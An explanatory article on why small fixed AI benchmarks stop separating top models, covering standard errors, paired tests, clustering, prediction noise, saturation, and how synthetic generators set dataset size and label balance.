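# Why small fixed benchmarks stop separating the best AI models, and how synthetic generators control dataset size and label balance

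## What a benchmark score is, and what size and balance mean

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. It has questions, a correct answer for each, and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new method works. How informative the scores are depends partly on how many questions there are and how evenly the correct answers are spread across the possible ones. If there are few questions, or one answer is far more common than the rest, models of different ability can get nearly the same score.

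Benchmarks took their present form in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded years of ambitious promises about translation and vision, and it needed a way to tell whether the field was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the agency settled on what is now called the Common Task Framework. Everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the organisers grade the results on data the competitors have not seen. Such a benchmark has a problem, a dataset split into a part for learning and a part for testing, a metric, and a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of models by score. In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, the problem is to recognise a handwritten digit from 0 to 9 in a small image. The best methods now get about 99.87% of the test images right.

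An *item* is one question or example in a benchmark, with its correct answer. The correct answer is also called the item's *label*, especially when the possible answers form a short fixed list such as yes and no. The *test set* is the collection of items on which researchers score a model, and *n* is the number of items in it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of evaluation practice, makes it part of the definition that a test set is separate from the training data. The commonest metric is *accuracy*, the share of items a model gets right. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model is right on item $i$ and 0 when it is wrong, then

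$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

People usually care about how a model performs beyond these particular $n$ items, though. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes explicit the usual assumption that the items are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population, and that the quantity of interest is the model's average over that population. The published accuracy is an estimate of that average. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the model (so no training on them), each item is drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough items, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Miller also points out that a score usually means little without other models' scores for comparison. Much of a benchmark's value therefore lies in its *discriminative power*, its ability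 to show reliably which of two models is better.

### Why researchers keep using the same test set

A *fixed benchmark* is one whose items stay the same from one model to the next, often for many years. Textbooks consider this bad practice, and statisticians recommend using the test data only once, at the end. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt notes that machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers contain results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes.

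The best argument for sharing a test set comes from an experiment described in *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new items, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field, but the order of the models hardly changed. So if each laboratory collected its own test items, even with great care, their scores would not be comparable, whereas models tested on the same items can be ranked meaningfully.

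Cost matters too. Some 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries labelled the images in ImageNet. Trust also matters, because researchers who choose their own test can pick one that makes their method look good. Using a well-known benchmark removes the suspicion that they did so.

These pressures reinforce themselves. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a research community uses all its datasets equally and 1 when it uses only one. The coefficient rose by about 0.11, though the rise was weaker in language research, and by 2020 the median community's coefficient was 0.60. Language models have since become the main subject of benchmarking, and reported scores are still concentrated on a few benchmarks. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang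 and colleagues, 2026) found 416 candidate benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released from 2025 to April 2026. Yet 61 of the models had scores on the same school mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and 56 had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

Developers who repeatedly see their scores on one test set can gradually fit their models to its accidents, but this seems to have happened less than theory would predict. The models in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiment kept their order on fresh items, and a study of over a hundred machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle found little sign of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which reveal little about individual test items. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this protection weakens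 when a benchmark reports several scores per model, because a model can then be best in many ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback covered separate tasks, the final entry ranked first on the reused items, but not on held-out ones, in 95% of trials on average. When the feedback covered only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

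### Two meanings of size

People call a dataset large or small without saying whether they mean the test set or the training set. *Test set size* is the number of items a model is scored on, the $n$ above. *Training set size* is the number of examples a model learns from beforehand. MNIST has 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images.

The 60 language-model benchmarks examined in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. Some of the best-known benchmarks are small. The evaluation section of *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, lists 30 problems for each year's AIME, 164 for the programming test HumanEval, 198 for the graduate science test GPQA-Diamond and 1,319 for the school arithmetic test GSM8K. Because AIME has so few problems, the researchers ran each one 32 times and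 averaged the results. Averaging reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but the test still has only 30 items, and a small $n$ limits how small a difference between models it can detect.

Training set size affects how good a model becomes. Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Synbols*, trained seven image-recognition networks on computer-drawn letters, first with a dataset of 100,000 images and then with one of a million. The simplest network's accuracy rose from 15% to 63%. They used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, so both sets grew tenfold. The improvement must come from the extra training examples, because a larger test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't tend to raise it.

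### Three meanings of balance

*Label balance* is how evenly the correct answers are spread over the possible answers. It should be stated separately for the test data and the training data.

The label balance of the test data determines what a model can score without reading the questions. The *majority-class baseline* is the score from always giving the most common answer. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gathered about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. About 62% of the answers were yes, so always answering "yes" would score about 62%. The paper's best model trained only on BoolQ's own 9,400 training questions scored 69.6%, 7 or 8 points above the baseline.

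A model learns from the label balance of its training data. A model trained on four yes answers for every no can lower its training error by favouring yes, whatever the question. The training and test sets often have matching balances, because the usual procedure is to collect one set of items and split it at random. But an experimenter can also train on skewed data and test on even data, or the other way round.

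The third meaning is the mix of question types. ImageNet's competition version has 1,000 classes, and 118 of them are breeds of dog. Even if the labels were perfectly balanced, with the same number of images in every class, more than a tenth of the score would depend on telling dog breeds apart. Labels can also vary with question type. When one of the BoolQ researchers sorted 200 questions by topic, yes was the right answer for 54.5% of the sports questions and 87.5% of those about fictional events, though the second figure is based on only eight questions. Clark and colleagues concluded that knowing the topic would not help a guesser beat the majority-class baseline, because yes was the better guess for every topic.

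### Trained classifiers and pretrained language models

How much each of these properties matters depends on how the model is trained and tested. A *classifier* trained on the dataset learns from the benchmark's training items and then chooses among a fixed list of labels. MNIST and BoolQ were designed for such models. A *pretrained language model* learns to predict text from huge amounts of web data, and it is usually given the benchmark only as a series of prompts.

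| Property | Classifier trained on the dataset | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Test set size | Limits the precision of the score | Same |
| Training set size | Limits what the model can learn | Irrelevant, unless developers train it further on the dataset |
| Label balance in the test data | Fixes the majority-class baseline | Same |
| Label balance in the training data | Can teach the model to favour one answer | Irrelevant, with the same exception |
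| Mix of question types | Affects both learning and the score | Affects the score |

"Irrelevant" in the table refers to the benchmark's own training items. A language model's other training data matters a great deal, but the people running the test generally don't know what was in it and can't control it. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed. A worse model may score higher because it happened to be trained on more material like the test. One remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific examples before testing, which would make the benchmark's training set relevant again. A language model may also tend to answer yes for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, and this will raise its score on a test where most of the correct answers are yes, just as it would for a classifier.

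### An example with 300 items

Suppose a yes/no benchmark has 300 items, and the correct answer is yes for 240 of them and no for 60. Model A answers 95% of the yes items and 50% of the no items correctly. Model B answers 95% of the yes items and 70% of the no items correctly.

| | Right on the 240 yes items | Right on the 60 no items | Right in all | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 228 | 30 | 258 | 86% |
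| Model B | 228 | 42 | 270 | 90% |
| Always answering yes | 240 | 0 | 240 | 80% |

The models are invented, but the proportions are realistic. Three hundred items is more than HumanEval or GPQA-Diamond has. Clark and colleagues found a similar skew, with 80% yes answers both in QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions, and among the yes/no questions they picked out of MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset.

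On a leaderboard, B would rank four points above A. That lead is 12 items, all among the 60 whose answer is no. It may not show that B is the better model, because A might draw level or move ahead on another 300 items from the same source. More items would help to resolve this sampling uncertainty.

It is also unclear how well the 86% reflects A's ability. Answering yes to everything would score 80%, only six points lower, and on the no items A does no better than a coin flip. More items would not help. With 300,000 items in the same proportions, A would still score about 86%. That score would be an excellent estimate of A's accuracy on questions where four in five answers are yes, but that accuracy might not reflect the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

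### Synthetic generators

When questions are collected from people, size and balance mostly depend on what the collection happens to yield. A *synthetic generator* is a program that produces items and their correct answers from parameters that the experimenter sets. A simple one might write questions like "Is 47 greater than 32?" The experimenter sets the number of items and the share of yes answers. For each item, the program first picks the answer, then draws two different whole numbers at random. It puts the larger number first if the answer is yes and second if it is no. A request for 300 items with 80% yes gives 240 yes items and 60 no items, the same proportions as in the example above. Changing the two settings gives 3,000 items split evenly. Nobody has to label the items, because the program chose each answer before it wrote the question.

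Synbols, the source of the computer-drawn letters, is a generator of this kind for images. The user sets how the symbols vary, for instance in font, scale, rotation and position, and how many images to generate, such as `n_samples=10000`. Lacoste and colleagues built it partly because the small fixed datasets of the time no longer separated models. Their simplest network scored 98.5% on MNIST and their best scored 99.7%, but on 100,000 generated letters the same two scored 15% and 97%. The wider gap came from the difficulty of the images, which the parameters also control, rather than from the number of test items or the balance of the labels.

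## Test set size: how small a difference between two models can be detected

In the 300-item example, Model B scored 90% and Model A 86%, a lead of 12 items that might disappear on a new set of items. The more scores vary from one set to another, the less we can trust the lead. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. It shrinks as the test set grows, and it determines how many items a test needs to usually detect a gap of a given size.

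### The standard error of a score

Take one item at random from the population that the benchmark stands for. A model with true accuracy $p$ scores 1 on it with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score, meaning its average squared distance from $p$, is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. If the items are independent, their variances add, so the number of right answers on $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

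$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The true accuracy $p$ is unknown, so in practice the observed accuracy replaces it in the formula. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 300}$, or 2.0 percentage points, for A and 1.7 points for B. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score will contain the true accuracy in about 95% of draws. A's interval runs from 82.1% to 89.9% and B's from 86.6% to 93.4%. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

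### The standard error of a difference

The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle which model is better. What matters is the standard error of the gap between them. If the models had answered separate sets of items, their errors would be independent and their variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} .$$

This comes to 2.65 points, so B's 4-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in about 13% of draws.

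But A and B answered the same items, and a *paired comparison* uses this. For each item, let $D_i$ be B's score minus A's. It is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 if they agree. The lead is the average of the $D_i$, and its standard error is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$, where

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. It is usually positive, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A positive $\rho$ reduces the variance. With $\rho = 0.5$, the variance in the example falls from 0.210 to 0.106, and the standard error of the lead falls to 1.9 points.

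Pairing makes a difference easier to detect when the models' errors are correlated, because the models then disagree on fewer items. With independent errors, A and B would disagree on about 64 of the 300 items, and B would win these by 38 to 26. With a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on only about 32, and B would win by 22 to 10. B leads by 12 in both cases, but a fair coin is much less likely to produce a lead of at least 12 in 32 tosses than in 64. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, compares the split of disagreements with what a fair coin would produce.

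A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance of a difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score alone. For two models of similar accuracy, that amounts to a correlation of about 0.5. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, took 40 pairs from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needs fewer items than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15, which implies a slightly higher correlation. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is a paired one.)

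### How many items a comparison needs

A test can indicate a difference between two equally good models, or it can miss a real difference. The tester sets the accepted chance of the first error, called the *significance level* $\alpha$, usually at 5%. The chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is the test's *power*, written $1-\beta$, which researchers often set at 80%.

To count as significant at 5%, an observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap, $\delta$. For 80% of them to clear the threshold, $\delta$ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\delta$ must equal $(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$, and solving for $n$ gives the required number of items:

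$$N^* = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2} .$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the 1.96 and $z_{1-\beta}$ is the 0.84. Both are points on the normal distribution, or bell curve. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

For the 4-point gap between A and B, $N^*$ is about 1,032 items if the models' errors are independent and about 522 if the correlation between them is 0.5. The 300-item test is too small in both cases. If the true gap is 4 points, the difference measured on 300 items would be significant in about 33% of draws with independent errors and 57% with a correlation of 0.5.

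A 57% chance means that a 300-item test will often produce a significant result by luck. For example, the 22-to-10 split has a p-value of 0.034 in the usual approximate version of McNemar's test, which counts as significant, but just over 0.05 in the exact version. Kotawala found a real case on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with 10,042 items. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart, with a p-value of 0.049 in the approximate test and 0.054 in the exact one. HellaSwag had only about half the items needed to detect a gap of that size reliably. If a result only just reaches significance and the true gap equals the observed one, a repeat on new items has about an even chance of being significant.

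Turning the formula round gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually find:

$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The table applies it to the example and to four well-known tests, assuming that the models have accuracies like A's and B's and answer each item once.

| Test | Items | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
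|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 9.1 points | 6.5 points |
| The example | 300 | 7.4 points | 5.3 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test) | 12,032 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

For models that score near 50%, these figures are about 50% larger, because $p(1-p)$ is greatest there. The required number of items grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 1-point gap takes sixteen times as many items as detecting a 4-point gap, or more than 8,000 even with the correlation.

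Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. In 1,000 random subsamples of size $N^*$ for each pair, McNemar's test found the gap 80% to 83% of the time, against a target of 80%. Kotawala also describes an easy mistake, which is to take the per-model number of items that some popular power calculators return for an unpaired test and multiply it by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

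### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) argued that test sets in language research are often too small. Kotawala's analysis of two public leaderboards shows how common the problem is in rankings of language models. Kotawala calls a pair of models *unresolved* if the test has fewer items than $N^*$ for the gap between them. This means the test is too small to detect such a gap reliably, though the two models may still differ.

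The first leaderboard was version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models. Kotawala compared every pair of five small models from 2023 and 2024 on four tests, making 40 comparisons. The eleven unresolved comparisons were all seven with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved.

The second ranking was the top ten on MMLU-Pro, where four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved despite the 12,032 items. The models in sixth and seventh place were 0.08 points apart, or about ten questions. No practical test could separate them reliably, so it would be better to report a tie. Two newer models, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, were neighbours in a panel of four, and their 2.8-point gap was also unresolved on 1,350 MMLU-Pro items.

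These counts come from testing each pair as if it were the only one of interest, but readers use a leaderboard to compare many pairs. With a 5% significance level and 40 pairs of equally good models, two pairs would look different by chance on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors and roughly doubles the number of items needed for each pair. The number of unresolved pairs then rises from 11 to 14 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and stays at four on MMLU-Pro.

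Leaderboards also keep growing, and checking for significance after every new batch of results raises the chance of a false positive. A stricter test that accounts for this repeated checking leaves 14 of the 40 pairs and five of the nine neighbours unresolved.

A similar analysis is possible even if developers publish only overall scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 by their scores on MMLU, the 14,042-question predecessor of MMLU-Pro. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking weren't statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas had no results for individual questions and so had to use an unpaired test, which probably overestimates the number of non-significant gaps.

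### Items that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that items are independent, and many tests break this assumption. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong together, so the second question on a passage provides less new information than the first. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a term for each pair of items in the same group:

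$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs in the same group}} d_i\,d_j .$$

Here $d_i$ is the model's score on item $i$ minus its overall accuracy, and the sum counts each pair once. The added term is large if a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, and near zero if the groups make no difference. For Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 arithmetic problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test like DROP.

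Clustering matters especially for synthetic tests, because a program can turn one template into any number of items. GSM-Symbolic does this with school arithmetic problems by changing details such as the numbers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 such problems. The standard deviation of the model's score across sets was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when each used 10 templates with 10 versions of each.

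The extra versions add little information. If groups have $m$ items each and $r$ is the correlation between items in the same group, clustering multiplies the variance by approximately $1 + (m-1)r$, a standard result. Qiu estimated $r$ at 0.74, so with 10 versions per template the variance is about 7.7 times as large, and the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones. The ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for clustering, so it stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

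Items written by people can be less alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and for a typical system, which project a task comes from explains only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects measured a system only about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Kotawala applied a clustering correction to MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as the clusters, and the number of neighbouring pairs in the ranking that could not be separated rose from four to six. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap takes 432 items without the correction and 13,621 with it, because most of the gap comes from a few subjects.

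Whether to make this correction depends on what a new version of the test would cover. If it would cover other subjects, six is the better count. If it would keep the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the differences between subjects don't add sampling error, and the original four is closer. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, Qiu found that variation between combinations of topic and difficulty appeared to widen the error a great deal, but this effect disappeared once every draw had the same mix. Kotawala's count also depends on how one groups the items. It was five with half-subjects and nine with groups based on difficulty, so Kotawala presents it as a sensitivity check.

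### Variation in a model's answers

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, because its software usually picks words partly at random. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of items. Their variances add:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of items' expected scores} + \text{average variance of repeated answers}.$$

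Researchers can reduce prediction noise by running the model several times on each item and averaging the scores, since $K$ attempts divide that part of the variance by $K$. Repeated runs don't reduce data noise. Miller considers a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Two attempts per item then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under these assumptions, the 32 runs that some researchers use would lower the standard error on the 30 problems of a year's AIME from 9.1 points to 5.4, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.3.

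Averaging helps more when two models answer the same items, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. Wang found that most of the remaining noise is usually prediction noise. On HumanEval, with accuracies near 50%, an unpaired comparison of single attempts needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4.

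The number of items a test needs depends on how many answers per item a researcher averages. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 969 items, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. This calculation assumes no prediction noise and a variance of 1/9 for the difference. However, the variance should be 1/12 given Miller's assumed correlation of 0.5, which lowers the result to 727 items. Wang's rule of thumb implies about 2,200 items for the same gap if the models score near 50% and answer each item once.

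Miller advises against making a model less random by lowering its *temperature*, the setting that controls how it picks words. The model may then always be right on an item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time, so the items differ more from each other and data noise increases. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this warning. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made data noise the larger part of the total noise but left the total about the same.

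Repeated runs also can't replace a standard error that accounts for the choice of items. Some developers run a test several times and report the spread of the results as their error bar. Wang criticises this practice in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The spread between runs on the same items doesn't include data noise, so it can make a small test look very precise.

### Variation in prompts and judges

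Some tests have no answer key and use another language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. This adds error that more items won't reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that also account for the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In two applications, safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreements between judges on particular items accounted for another 17%.

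The problem is much smaller on tests with an answer key. When Messing tried four versions of the prompt on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. For such tests, the formulas above capture most of the error. A 1-point gap between two models could still come from the prompt if their developers used different ones.

### Tests with fewer than 100 items

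The 1.96 in these formulas comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent items approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

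The formula fails at a perfect score. If a model solves all 30 of a year's AIME problems, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian method. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 runs from about 89% to 100%. For small paired comparisons, only their Bayesian method was reliable.

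The best models are still compared on very small tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index in October with nine evaluations. One has 40 research-level physics problems from CritPt v2, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5.5 61%. Another, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 research tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 59% and GPT-6.1 Sol 58%. The text of the announcement gives no error bars.

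On 40 items, a 3-point lead is about one problem. With a correlation of 0.5 and a single attempt per problem, the standard error of the gap would be over 7 points, and the minimum detectable effect about 20. Artificial Analysis must have averaged several attempts, since 69% of 40 isn't close to a whole number, which makes the scores more precise. If averaging halved the error, in line with Wang's figures for HumanEval, Astra's 11-point lead over Opus would be about three standard errors and probably real, but its 3-point lead over Sol would be less than one standard error.

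Astra's 4-point lead over Opus on Terminal-Bench-Science amounts to fewer than three of the 70 tasks, which is within the noise on either assumption. The test is large enough to separate Astra from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 34%. These two tests make up a quarter of the overall index. If models attempt each task once, these two tests alone would give a model's index score a standard error of a little over 1 point, and the top two models, Opus and Astra, were 1 point apart.

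Ranking the best models on a test where they solve 60% or 70% of the problems is an ordinary statistical comparison, so it needs an ordinary number of items even if the problems are hard. Wang accepts small tests in special cases, since a model that solves a famous open problem has shown something even with a sample of one. But a single success is this informative only when nobody expected it.

### Whether the items are a sample at all

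These calculations assume a random sample of problems, which the 40 physics problems are not. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Removing these easy problems also made the gaps between models look larger without adding evidence. If two models always solve the 30 removed problems, an 11-point gap on the other 40 is a gap of about 6 points on all 70, and both gaps come from the same differences in the models' answers.

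A benchmark's items can also be treated as the whole population rather than a sample. B's 12-item lead on the 300 items then needs no error bar. Kotawala accepts that the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test unless the items stand for a larger population. Treating the items as fixed can be reasonable, and Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers it right for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems.

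Even so, the scores of a model that answers partly at random need error bars, because it would get a different score if it were run again on the same items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, on the benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, on all similar questions. The error bars for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they leave out data noise. Ye describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy has no error, though its score on new problems could be quite different.

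Confusing the two quantities can make an interval too wide or too narrow. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues on repeated runs of programming tests, where the usual interval treats every attempt as a separate item. That interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones. The choice of quantity can also change a ranking. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Its comparison uses GPQA-Diamond.

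For most uses of a benchmark, generalized accuracy is what matters. Wang's example of an exception is a driving theory test whose questions are all public, where the goal is to know those questions. People who use HumanEval to choose a model almost always want to know how well it writes programs, and the 164 problems are useful only as evidence of that. Anyone who defends a ranking by treating the problems as the whole population can't also claim that the higher-ranked model is better at programming.

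Hardly anyone draws benchmark items at random from a defined population. People write them, collect them from whatever sources are available and discard some. Scores on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet dropped far more than random sampling would explain. The standard error is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because it assumes that new items would come from exactly the same source, and a change of source adds more. A synthetic generator can meet the assumption of random sampling exactly, because the program does draw its items at random, but only from the population that its templates and settings define.

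## Saturation: when the best models can no longer be ranked

As models improve, an unchanged benchmark can lose its ability to rank them. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level observed on it. *Stagnation* requires only that the top models be statistically indistinguishable, whatever their scores.

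### Stagnation, human-level scores and solved tasks

A stagnated benchmark may recover. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Models' scores clustered on its first version without reaching a ceiling, and the plateau ended when developers began building models differently.

When scores plateau, it is often hard to tell whether models have stopped improving or reached the benchmark's ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, leaving about a fifth of the tasks unsolved. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other in March, a gap of six or seven tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that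 its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. If no model can pass those 82 by doing what the task description asks, the ceiling is about 84% and the leaders were already close to it.

Reaching human-level performance is different from saturation, since models can pass a human baseline and still differ measurably from each other. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, nine people averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench team used to claim on its website that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has now crossed the claim out. If a model has just passed 83.7%, a better one could still score about 16 points higher. The baseline is also only a rough estimate, because another nine people might have averaged several points more or less.

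Saturation also doesn't prove that models have mastered the task. On MATH-500, the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues also list the benchmark as contaminated, meaning that test problems have turned up in training data, so these scores alone could reflect skill, memorization or both. Few people doubt that the best current models can do mathematics at this level, but the evidence for that comes from harder problems.

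### Why ceilings hurt

When models score close to 100%, error rates are more informative than scores. Models that score 98% and 99% are only one point apart on a leaderboard, but the second makes half as many errors, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on its answers.

Suppose one model has error rate $e$ and a better one has $e/2$. The gap between them is $e/2$. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference on one item is $e(1-e) + \tfrac{e}{2}(1-\tfrac{e}{2})$. With 5% significance and 80% power, the sample-size formula from the previous section becomes

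$$N^* = 7.85\left(\frac{6}{e} - 5\right) \approx \frac{47}{e} .$$

The approximation leaves out a constant of about 39 items, which matters little when $e$ is small. The table uses the full expression, and its last column repeats the calculation for models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Error rates | Gap in score | Items needed, independent errors | Items needed, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
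| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 196 | 102 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 432 | 226 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 2.5 points | 903 | 475 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2,316 | 1,222 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 points | 4,671 | 2,467 |

Each time models halve their error rate, it takes about twice as many items to detect the next halving. This is because the gap between models shrinks in proportion to the error rate $e$, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{e}$. Pairing roughly halves the number of items needed, but that number still grows as error rates fall.

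So a fixed test becomes less able to separate models as they improve. The 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond can reliably detect a halved error rate only if the weaker model gets at least 20% of them wrong, or 11% if the two models' results on the questions have a correlation of 0.5. In Amin's data, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%, an error rate of 8.7%. Detecting that a new model had halved that rate would take about 500 questions, or 264 with the same correlation.

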